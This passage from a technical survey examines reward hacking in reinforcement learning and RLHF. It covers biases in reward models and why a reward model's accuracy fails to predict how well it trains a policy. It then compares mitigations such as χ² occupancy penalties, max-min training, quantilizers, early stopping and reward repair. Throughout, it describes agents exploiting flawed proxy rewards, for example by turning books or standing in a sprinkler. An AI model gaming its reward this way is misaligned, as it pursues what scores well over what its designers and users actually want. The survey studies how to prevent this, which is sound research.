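- Rewards varied with how closely a text matched the style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues measured this by how probable that model found the text compared with other language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for some pairs of reward model and language model it was between 0.2 and 0.4 in size.

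A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 1% of the variation in reward ranks, and 0.4 to 16%. Even the weak effects could matter, because training can shift a policy far towards one style if nothing in the true reward penalises that style. Fein and colleagues did not test this, since they measured the reward models and not policies trained on them.

### Why accuracy does not predict how well a reward model trains a policy

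Benchmarks usually score a reward model by the share of existing comparisons in which it ranks the answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons this score can be misleading: the size of the differences between rewards and the source of the answers.

To see why size matters, take a language model that gives answer A with probability $p$ and answer B otherwise, where $p$ depends on an adjustable number $z$ through the usual formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The expected reward is $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$, and its slope in $z$ is

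$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B).$$

If $p$ is one half, rewards of 1 and 0 give a slope of 0.25, while rewards of 0.51 and 0.5 give a slope of 0.0025. Both reward models rank the answers correctly, but the second gives the training algorithm a signal a hundred times weaker. Rescaling the rewards does not always solve this, because the large differences in reward may be between answers that the policy almost never writes.

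Reward variance measures how much the reward varies across the answers that the policy actually writes. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to this variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes the minimum time ten times longer. They also show, in a simplified setting with one adjustable number per answer, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that has almost no accuracy. The fast model gives a single good answer a far higher reward than all the others and gets nearly every other comparison wrong.

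The source of the answers matters because, during training, the reward model scores only the policy's own answers, not the benchmark's. On-policy accuracy is the share of pairs of the current policy's answers that the reward model ranks correctly. Off-policy accuracy is the same measure for answers from elsewhere, such as an existing dataset. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts and varied the share of prompts whose answers came from the initial policy, Pythia-2.8B. A strong existing reward model served as the true reward and labelled all the pairs. They also tested the true reward itself and a version that ranked answers the same way but with smaller differences between their rewards.

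| Reward used for training | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| True reward with smaller differences | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

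On-policy accuracy mostly falls as off-policy accuracy rises. The model in the 0% row would score highest of the five on a benchmark of existing answers, although it is the worst at ranking what the policy writes. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. The accuracy correlations are negative in large part because the last two rows combine perfect accuracy with low variance. On-policy accuracy and variance rise together among the five learned models, so it is impossible to tell from these five alone which of the two matters. The last row is the clearest evidence that variance matters, because a perfectly accurate reward led to slower progress there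 than several much less accurate rewards did.

In the first few passes, training on some learned rewards even gives a higher true return than training on the true reward. This lead disappears with longer training, because the true return under a learned reward levels off earlier and may fall. Accuracy therefore matters more the longer training goes on. It also matters more for best-of-$n$ sampling, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer.

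Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, even with access to the true reward, can distinguish a bias correction that worked from one that pushed the policy towards some other flaw. When they penalised length, the policy gave shorter answers but was also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

### Telling the explanations apart

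A policy trained on a learned reward might fail because reinforcement learning did not find the best policy for that reward. To check this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score an expert trained on the true reward. In Reacher, the spinning arm got a return of 45.0 and the expert got 3.4, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than the optimisation.

HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, gave the opposite result. With the largest dataset, the learned reward was 191 for the trained policy and 816 for the expert. This ranking was correct, so the failure lay in the optimiser. The success rates alone (33% for the policy and 86% for the expert) would suggest another bad reward. The true reward in this task depends essentially on forward speed, which is a direct input to the reward model, and this probably explains why it was easy to learn.

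Limited capacity, in the sense of network size, explains little. The reward models ranked held-out pairs well, larger ones did not reliably train better policies in the robot tasks, and the disagreement between seeds in *Helping or Herding?* persisted over more than a tenfold increase in parameters. However, a network can be large enough to represent a feature and still not learn it. In Itch Scratching, a scratch requires touching the right spot, moving by a minimum distance and not pressing too hard. The reward model received all the measurements needed to detect a scratch, but neither more data nor a larger network made the policy succeed. Performance rose sharply once Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place.

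The labels in the robot experiments came from the true reward, so those results cannot be due to labellers really liking the supposedly irrelevant feature. For language models, the best test of that explanation is the set of counterfactual pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, because people and reward models judged the same answers. The results differ by feature. For lists, the reward models seem to have learned a preference that people really have, since people liked lists about as often as the reward models did. Labellers had also chosen the list 65.5% of the time in the reward models' training data when only one of the two answers was a list.

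Labellers had chosen the answer containing jargon only 54.4% of the time, but the reward models amplified this slight preference and favoured jargon much more strongly than people did in the test. The result for flattery is less clear. Reward models and people preferred the flattering answer at similar rates but disagreed on about 41% of the pairs. These comparisons are rough because they used only 100 pairs per feature and people who were not the original labellers.

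If people want a feature, it is relevant to reward, and a designer who corrects for it introduces a new error. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists bold text, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks among the biases to correct, but bold text can help a reader find the main point. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes that human preferences may depend partly on length, since people often favour detailed answers and sometimes ask for them.

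Missing variation in the data fits the widest range of these results. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that the coverage rule also applies to the standard RLHF method. A dataset's coverage and its labellers' taste are therefore separate things to measure. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that measures both. It extracts readable features from the answers, then reports which preferences can be measured from a dataset and which ones its labellers express.

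The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change the data's coverage but keep its amount fixed. The study of five reward models by Razin and colleagues is close to such an experiment. Replacing existing answers with the policy's own answers to the same prompts raised on-policy accuracy from 58.7% to 66.0%. In the robot tasks, by contrast, a 67-fold increase in pairs of the same kind left Reacher at 10% success.

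Collecting data from the policy itself may not fix the problem. Tien and colleagues also ran 50 rounds in which they sampled ten new runs from the latest policy, added comparisons involving them, and updated both the reward and the policy. The policies still performed poorly, even though the learned reward's test error stayed very low. They call the experiment preliminary, and the updates in each round were short. But each update gives the policy a new reward to exploit, so the behaviour that needs comparing can change as fast as the data arrive.

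## Methods that restrict behaviour or remove unwanted reward differences

Data rarely determine a reward completely, so designers usually have to optimise a proxy they know is wrong somewhere. They can limit which policies the agent reaches, limit how hard it optimises, or change the reward itself. Each approach needs some knowledge that the proxy does not contain, and its guarantee is only as reliable as that knowledge.

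### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer often has a policy that already works reasonably well, such as a model of ordinary human driving or a language model trained on example answers. A distance penalty lowers the agent's score as its behaviour moves away from this reference policy. RLHF usually measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

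A proxy can still be hackable under a limit on distance from the reference policy. If the reference policy gives every action a positive probability, all policies close enough to it satisfy the limit, so the class still contains an open set and the theorem about continuous variation still applies. In the two-state environment, a reference policy that chooses actions uniformly at random is at (0.5, 0.5) in the plot. Moving from there to (0.51, 0.45) raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and only a very tight limit would rule out this small change.

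Limiting how far a policy's visit counts can be from the reference policy's also bounds how much true return it can lose. Two policies' true returns differ by at most the distance between their visit counts times the length of the true reward vector, after we remove the part that contributes the same amount to every policy's return. For the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2), that length is about 2.17, so a policy whose visit counts are within 0.1 of the reference policy's can lose or gain at most 0.22 in true return. Tightening the limit lowers both bounds.

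### Distance between actions and distance between visit counts

Penalties on action probabilities are easy to compute, but small changes in these probabilities can add up to large changes in how much time the agent spends in each state. Suppose an agent starts in a useful state, and one of its actions moves it permanently to a useless state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reference policy that takes this action 1% of the time spends 50% of its discounted time in the useful state. A policy that takes it 2% of the time spends 34% there, although the KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is 0.004 per step.

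A longer horizon makes this worse. With a discount factor of 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, the useful share again falls from 50% to about 33%, but the divergence per step is ten times smaller. If the proxy gives the useless state too much reward, a penalty on action probabilities may be too weak to prevent this shift.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no choice of scale fixes this in general. Their proof covers all f-divergences, a family of distances that average some convex function of the ratio of two probabilities, and any strictly increasing function that turns the distance into a penalty. For every correlation between 0 and 1, they construct an environment much like the one above in which some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalised proxy but has a lower true return.

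A chatbot that gives a single answer to a prompt is an exception. The two kinds of distance are equal in this case because the chatbot's action is the whole answer and nothing happens after it. They can differ when a language model holds long conversations or uses tools, because the environment then responds in ways the model does not control.

### A lower bound on the true return

The correlation-based definition of a proxy leads to a penalty that comes with a guarantee. Let $\mu_\pi$ be the visit counts of policy $\pi$, scaled to sum to 1, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ those of the reference policy. Standardise both rewards by subtracting their mean under $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and dividing by their standard deviation, $\sigma$ for the true reward and $\tilde\sigma$ for the proxy. The correlation $r$ is the average product of the standardised rewards over the states and actions that the reference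 policy visits. The χ² divergence measures the distance between visit counts:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}.$$

Let $\Delta$ and $\tilde\Delta$ be the gains in average true and proxy reward from switching from the reference policy to $\pi$. If $\pi$ never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\tilde\Delta}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

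The proof splits the standardised proxy into $r$ times the standardised true reward and a remainder, which has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change in visit counts can shift the mean of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any proxy gain beyond the remainder's largest possible shift must therefore come from the true reward.

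In the two-state environment, with random choice as the reference policy, the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1) has a correlation of 0.92 with the true reward (0, 3, 2, 2). The policy $\pi_{10}$ has a χ² divergence of 1 from the reference policy and raises the proxy return from 3 to 5. The bound guarantees that the true return rises by at least 1.2, and it actually rises by 1.5, from 3.5 to 5.

The χ² divergence is especially sensitive to behaviour that is rare under the reference policy. If the correlation is 0.9 and the agent spends all its time on something the reference policy does 1% of the time, the standardised proxy must rise by more than 4.3 before the bound guarantees any gain. If the reference policy does it 0.01% of the time, the proxy must rise by more than 43, although the KL divergence only doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2.

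To use the bound, a designer trains the agent on the proxy return minus $\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Nobody can calculate χ² exactly in large environments, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the reference policy. The classifier's output gives an estimate of the ratio between how often the agent and the reference policy visit each state and action. They call the method occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO).

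They tested it on the traffic, COVID and insulin simulators, on RLHF, and on a small game about watering tomatoes. In the game, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears to be watered. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, with the traffic and insulin returns in thousands.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visit counts | Trained on true reward |
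|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| RLHF | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | – |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that happened without a penalty. In the traffic and insulin tasks, the χ² penalty on visit counts closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward, but in the COVID task it closed only 11%. A penalised agent cannot improve much on its reference policy if that policy hardly ever produces the good behaviour.

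These results also make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true return for each method. A designer who could measure the true return that well would have less need for a proxy. The theory suggests a penalty strength, but calculating it requires knowing the correlation between the proxy and true rewards.

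The bound also does not guarantee an improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the reference policy under both rewards, but no policy has a positive bound. In that environment, an agent that maximises the bound has no reason to switch from the reference policy.

### Preparing for the worst reward with a given correlation

The χ² bound holds for every true reward with the assumed correlation, but it is not the best such bound. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case exactly and train the agent to make it as good as possible. If $\tilde z$ is the average standardised proxy reward under the new policy, the worst true gain, in standard deviations of the true reward, is

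$$r\,\tilde z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\tilde z^2}.$$

The formula can be understood geometrically by splitting the change in visit counts, whose length is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, into a part of length $\tilde z$ along the proxy and a part at right angles to it. The correlation determines how much the part along the proxy changes the true return. It doesn't constrain the direction of the other part, so in the worst case the true reward falls along that part as steeply as the correlation allows. The χ² penalty applies to the whole change, including the part that the proxy measures correctly. For $\pi_{10}$ in the two-state environment, true return rises by 1.43 in the exact worst case, compared with the 1.2 that the earlier bound guarantees.

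Liu and colleagues also train a linear version, which assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. The next table compares both versions with ORPO. All returns are standardised, so the reference policy scores 0.

| Method | Traffic, true | Traffic, worst case | COVID, true | COVID, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.9 | −19,600 | −1.0 | −5,310,000 |
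| Max-min | 12.7 | −268 | 1.3 | −63 |
| Linear max-min | 16.5 | −11,900 | 3.7 | −682,000 |

The max-min policy has by far the best worst case, but its true return is a quarter lower than ORPO's in traffic and is also lower in the tomato game and RLHF. The unstandardised true return in RLHF was 16.0 for the reference policy, 16.1 for a policy trained on an ensemble of reward models, 16.3 for max-min and 16.5 for ORPO.

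All of these worst cases are below 0, the value the designer could guarantee by running the reference policy. Training therefore did not find the maximum of its own objective, and the improvements in true return are experimental results that the theory does not guarantee. Part of the problem is the classifier that ORPO uses to estimate χ². Liu and colleagues found that it gets too little training, so the agent still visits states and actions that the reference policy never visits, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Training the classifier for longer reduced these visits.

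Performance also depends heavily on the assumed correlation. In the tomato game, max-min policies trained with values from 0.2 to 0.6 had true returns between 6.7 and 8.2, above the reference policy's 6.0. With 0.1, or with 0.7 and above, the return dropped to about 1 or less. The failure at high values makes sense, because the agent trusts the proxy too much. At 0.1 the agent should be very cautious and at worst copy the reference policy, so its failure there is another sign of imperfect optimisation.

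The linear version is less pessimistic because it rules out implausible rewards. When Liu and colleagues restricted the worst-case reward to the features in the proxy, the linear policies scored 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the COVID task, better than the reference policy. When they used the features of the true reward instead, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee failed because the feature list was incomplete.

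### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), optimises less hard by choosing at random from the better part of a reference distribution. The designer picks a fraction $q$. The agent ranks its options by the proxy, keeps the top options that together make up that fraction of the reference distribution, and samples from them in their original proportions. With $q=1$ it imitates the reference distribution, and as $q$ approaches 0 it approaches full optimisation. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

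The guarantee is simple and requires no knowledge of how the proxy is wrong. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference distribution. So for any cost $c$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c]\ \le\ \frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{reference}}[c].$$

The cleaning robot has three hours and earns undeserved reward for turning books. With 150 books at one minute each, full optimisation makes it skip the attic and the bedroom, a loss of 3 to the owner. If human cleaners skip rooms worth 0.1 on average, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ that uses their routines as its reference distribution limits the owner's average loss to at most 1, even when every routine that skips a room ranks near the top by reward.

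A quantilizer gives the best-ranked options as much probability as it can without making any option more than $1/q$ times as likely as its reference probability. It therefore has the highest expected proxy return of any selection method that keeps to this cap. Best-of-$n$ sampling has a similar cap, since it makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely. For equally good answers with normally distributed errors, the reward model overrates the answer chosen by best-of-16 sampling by 1.77 standard deviations on average, and the one chosen by a quantilizer with $q=1/16$ by 1.97. The second figure is higher because the quantilizer selects slightly harder for high scores, and therefore for errors, within the same cap.

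The bound weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each action separately. Over ten actions with $q=0.5$, a disastrous sequence can become $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as likely. If the agent instead quantilizes once over whole policies, the factor is at most 2. Its visit counts are then at most twice those of the reference mixture, so χ² is at most 1. For general $q$, χ² is at most $1/q-1$, and a designer who knows the correlation can use this value in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound.

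*Embedded Agency* (2019) leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error or choose an acceptable risk. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, and failure may come suddenly. A quantilizer also has no particular reason to build new agents that are quantilizers. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also leaves open how an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

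The cost bound is weak if the reference distribution is itself dangerous or the cost is enormous. If one routine in a million has a cost of a billion, the expected cost under the reference distribution is 1,000, and with $q=0.01$ the bound allows 100,000.

### Stopping before the true return can fall

A designer can also train on the proxy at full strength and stop early. Karwowski and colleagues show how to choose the stopping point when the designer can bound the angle between the proxy and the true reward. They measure this angle after removing the part of each reward vector that no policy can affect.

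A steepest-ascent optimiser starts inside the set of possible visit counts, which forms a solid with flat faces, and moves straight in the direction of the proxy reward. If the angle between this direction and that of the true reward is below 90°, the true return rises too. When the path meets a face, it turns to follow it, and the new direction may lower the true return. Each further turn widens the angle between the path and the proxy, so the risk grows as optimisation continues.

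Let $\theta$ be the largest angle that the designer considers possible, and $\alpha$ the angle between the current step and the proxy. Some possible true reward then makes an angle of $\alpha+\theta$ with the step, and its return falls if this exceeds 90°. Training should therefore stop as soon as $\cos\alpha<\sin\theta$. In terms that a designer can measure, it should stop when

$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy return}}{\text{distance moved in visit counts}}<\sin\theta\times\text{length of the proxy vector}.$$

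The paper's pseudocode reverses this inequality, but the theorem and its corollary state it correctly. If the proxy gain per unit of distance shrinks along the path, as it does for steepest ascent, no other stopping point on the path gives a better worst case.

In the two-state environment, suppose training starts from random choice at (0.5, 0.5) and follows the steepest path for the proxy (0, 3, 2, 1). The path reaches the edge of the quadrilateral at (0.875, 0.375) and then follows the edge to $\pi_{10}$ at (1, 0). On the edge, $\alpha$ is about 61°, so this last stretch is safe if $\theta$ is at most 29°. (These angles are measured in the space of all four visit counts, so the plot distorts them.) The true reward (0, 3, 2, 2) makes an angle of 22° with the proxy, so a designer who knows this can let training run to the end.

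A designer who can only rule out angles above 30° has to stop at the edge, with a true return of 4.875 instead of 5, because the reward (0, 3, 2, 2.35) is also within 30° of the proxy. Under that reward, the last stretch lowers the return from 5.006 to 5.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule on small grid worlds and on randomly generated and tree-shaped environments, with random pairs of rewards. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose at first and then fell under stronger optimisation. The rule prevented every such fall, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller for small angles. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method only where avoiding a fall matters more than performance.

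They also derive an upper bound on how much true return early stopping can lose, but the bound is loose. In the example above, it is about 3.5, while the actual loss is 0.125.

The same paper describes a method that considers all policies instead of one training path. It rewards the part of the visit counts that lies along the proxy and subtracts $\tan\theta$ times the part at right angles to it. This is nearly the max-min objective of Liu and colleagues, in which the correlation takes the place of $\cos\theta$. A designer can estimate the correlation from a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, because it describes only that behaviour, whereas the angle covers everything the agent could do, including behaviour that nobody has observed. If the designer's bound on the angle is too small, the stopped policy can be as bad as a fully optimised one.

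### Repairing the reward with human feedback

All these methods leave the error in the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* instead keeps the designer's proxy and learns a correction from people's preferences. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs from this policy and from a reference policy.
3. Ask a person which run in each pair is better.
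4. Refit the correction to all the answers so far, and add it to the original proxy.

Training pushes policies towards behaviour that the reward overrates, so the comparisons concentrate on the errors that matter most. This changes which policies the data cover at the points where optimisation would otherwise cause harm.

The answers alone don't determine the correction. Suppose a person prefers an ordinary cleaner's run to the run of a robot that neglected two rooms to turn books. The correction could raise the reward for something the cleaner did, perhaps including the cleaner's mistakes, or lower the reward for turning books. Two extra terms in the training loss favour lowering the reward for turning books. One keeps the correction small on both runs when the original proxy ranked the pair correctly. The other keeps it small on the preferred run when the proxy ranked the pair wrongly.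 These terms work best when the proxy errs by giving too much reward, and their weight shrinks over time in case it doesn't.

The paper proves that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof assumes that people make no mistakes, that they judge runs by how far each falls short of optimal behaviour, that they compare every possible pair of runs from the two policies, and that the repaired reward is consistent with every answer.

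The paper concludes from this that the repaired reward is unhackable, but only for a class of two policies, the trained one and the reference policy, which means only that the reward does not rank these two in the wrong order. For a class in which the agent can vary its probabilities continuously, the repaired reward is still hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward or trivial.

The experiments used the traffic, COVID, insulin and tomato tasks, with simulated preferences based on the true reward. Within the available number of comparisons, reward repair matched or beat every alternative in all four tasks. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and optimising the unrepaired proxy with a distance penalty. After two updates, reward repair was ahead in every task except traffic, where it tied with standard RLHF. It also beat its reference policy in all four tasks,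 and it kept its advantage over the alternatives even when the reference policy was randomly initialised.

Without the two extra terms, performance was lower and less stable, because the corrected reward began to favour the reference policy's poor actions. In the insulin task, performance fell when training continued well beyond the amount used during repair, so the repaired reward still had errors that stronger optimisation could exploit.

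The method excludes fewer useful behaviours than a distance penalty because it does not keep the final policy close to the reference policy. But it requires human labour and a new round of reinforcement learning for each update. Real people would also have to judge complete runs, which last 5,760 steps in the insulin task.

### Training on pairs that differ in one feature

If a designer knows that some feature should not affect the reward, the reward model can learn this from pairs of examples that differ only in that feature. For a language model, these might be two answers with the same content, one of them written as a list. Suppose the reward model is a weighted sum of features, and the two answers differ by a vector $v$. If they are labelled equally good, the weights $w$ should satisfy $w\cdot v=0$. Ordinary preference data lack such ties, and adding this one stops the reward from varying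 arbitrarily in the direction $v$.

The standard loss for comparisons does this without modification. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two predicted rewards. A pair that labellers split evenly contributes

$$-\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}-\tfrac12\log\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}},$$

which is smallest at $\Delta=0$ and rises by about $\Delta^2/8$ for small differences. If the designer instead labels the plain answer as better every time, the loss keeps falling as the penalty on lists grows. A neutral feature then becomes a bad one. To remove an effect, the designer has to label ties as ties, or balance the labels.

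Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to correct the preferences their tests had revealed by fine-tuning a reward model on synthetic pairs that contrasted answers with more and less of a feature. On average, the model's disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The model and people also became closer in how often they chose the answer with more of the feature, with the gap falling from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on a general benchmark stayed about the same.

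Halving the gap is a clear improvement and reduces accuracy only slightly, but the theorem about continuous variation requires a slope of exactly zero. A small remaining preference for lists still rewards a policy for writing more of them whenever the choice affects nothing else in the reward. Pairs that vary one feature also give no information about other features, so if an answer can vary in 30 independent ways that nobody cares about, the designer needs pairs for all 30.

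Corrections can also overshoot, as in the reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise wordiness. They can instead move the problem elsewhere, as with the length penalty of Lamparth and colleagues. The geometry would predict this second effect, because if training fixes the slope along one direction and leaves others arbitrary, optimisation moves along the others.

### Deciding which differences are irrelevant

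Every method in this section relies on someone's judgement about which differences matter. Methods that use pairs make this judgement explicit. With a distance penalty, the judgement is in the choice of reference policy, because the penalty discourages any behaviour that is unusual for that policy, whether good or bad. Max-min training with linear rewards needs a list of features, and its guarantee failed when the list was wrong.

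In the two-state example, suppose a designer wrongly decides that the difference between $\pi_{00}$ and $\pi_{01}$ is irrelevant and trains the reward to tie them. If the true reward is (0, 3, 2, 2), the resulting proxy could be (0, 3, 2, 1). Full optimisation of this proxy still leads to $\pi_{10}$, the best policy. But if a new safety rule forbids action 1 in state 0, every remaining policy has a proxy return of 1, while the true return ranges from 1 for $\pi_{00}$ to 2 for $\pi_{01}$. The proxy then gives the agent no reason to prefer $\pi_{01}$, even though the difference the designer dismissed is now the only one that matters.

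Context can also change what people want. The owner of the cup-carrying robot may not care which side of the table it passes unless a child is asleep on the sofa to the left. Readers who ask for a quick answer want a shorter response than those who ask for a full explanation. People in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues liked lists, so a designer who trained the preference for lists out of the reward would have made it worse.

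Both kinds of error are risky under strong optimisation. If the reward still depends on a worthless feature, the agent pursues that feature for its own sake. If the reward no longer depends on a valued feature, the agent gives that feature up whenever doing so frees resources for something the proxy rewards, as with the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Designers therefore need evidence about whether each feature matters, for example from people who compare answers that differ only in that feature.

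That evidence has to cover the contexts in which the agent will work. A reward model that sees the user's request can learn that length matters for some requests and not for others, but only if the comparisons include both kinds. Ten features in twenty kinds of context require 200 sets of comparisons. Collecting preferences about the agent's own behaviour, as in reward repair, reduces this work because people judge only the differences that training produces, but they have to keep judging as the policy and its uses change.
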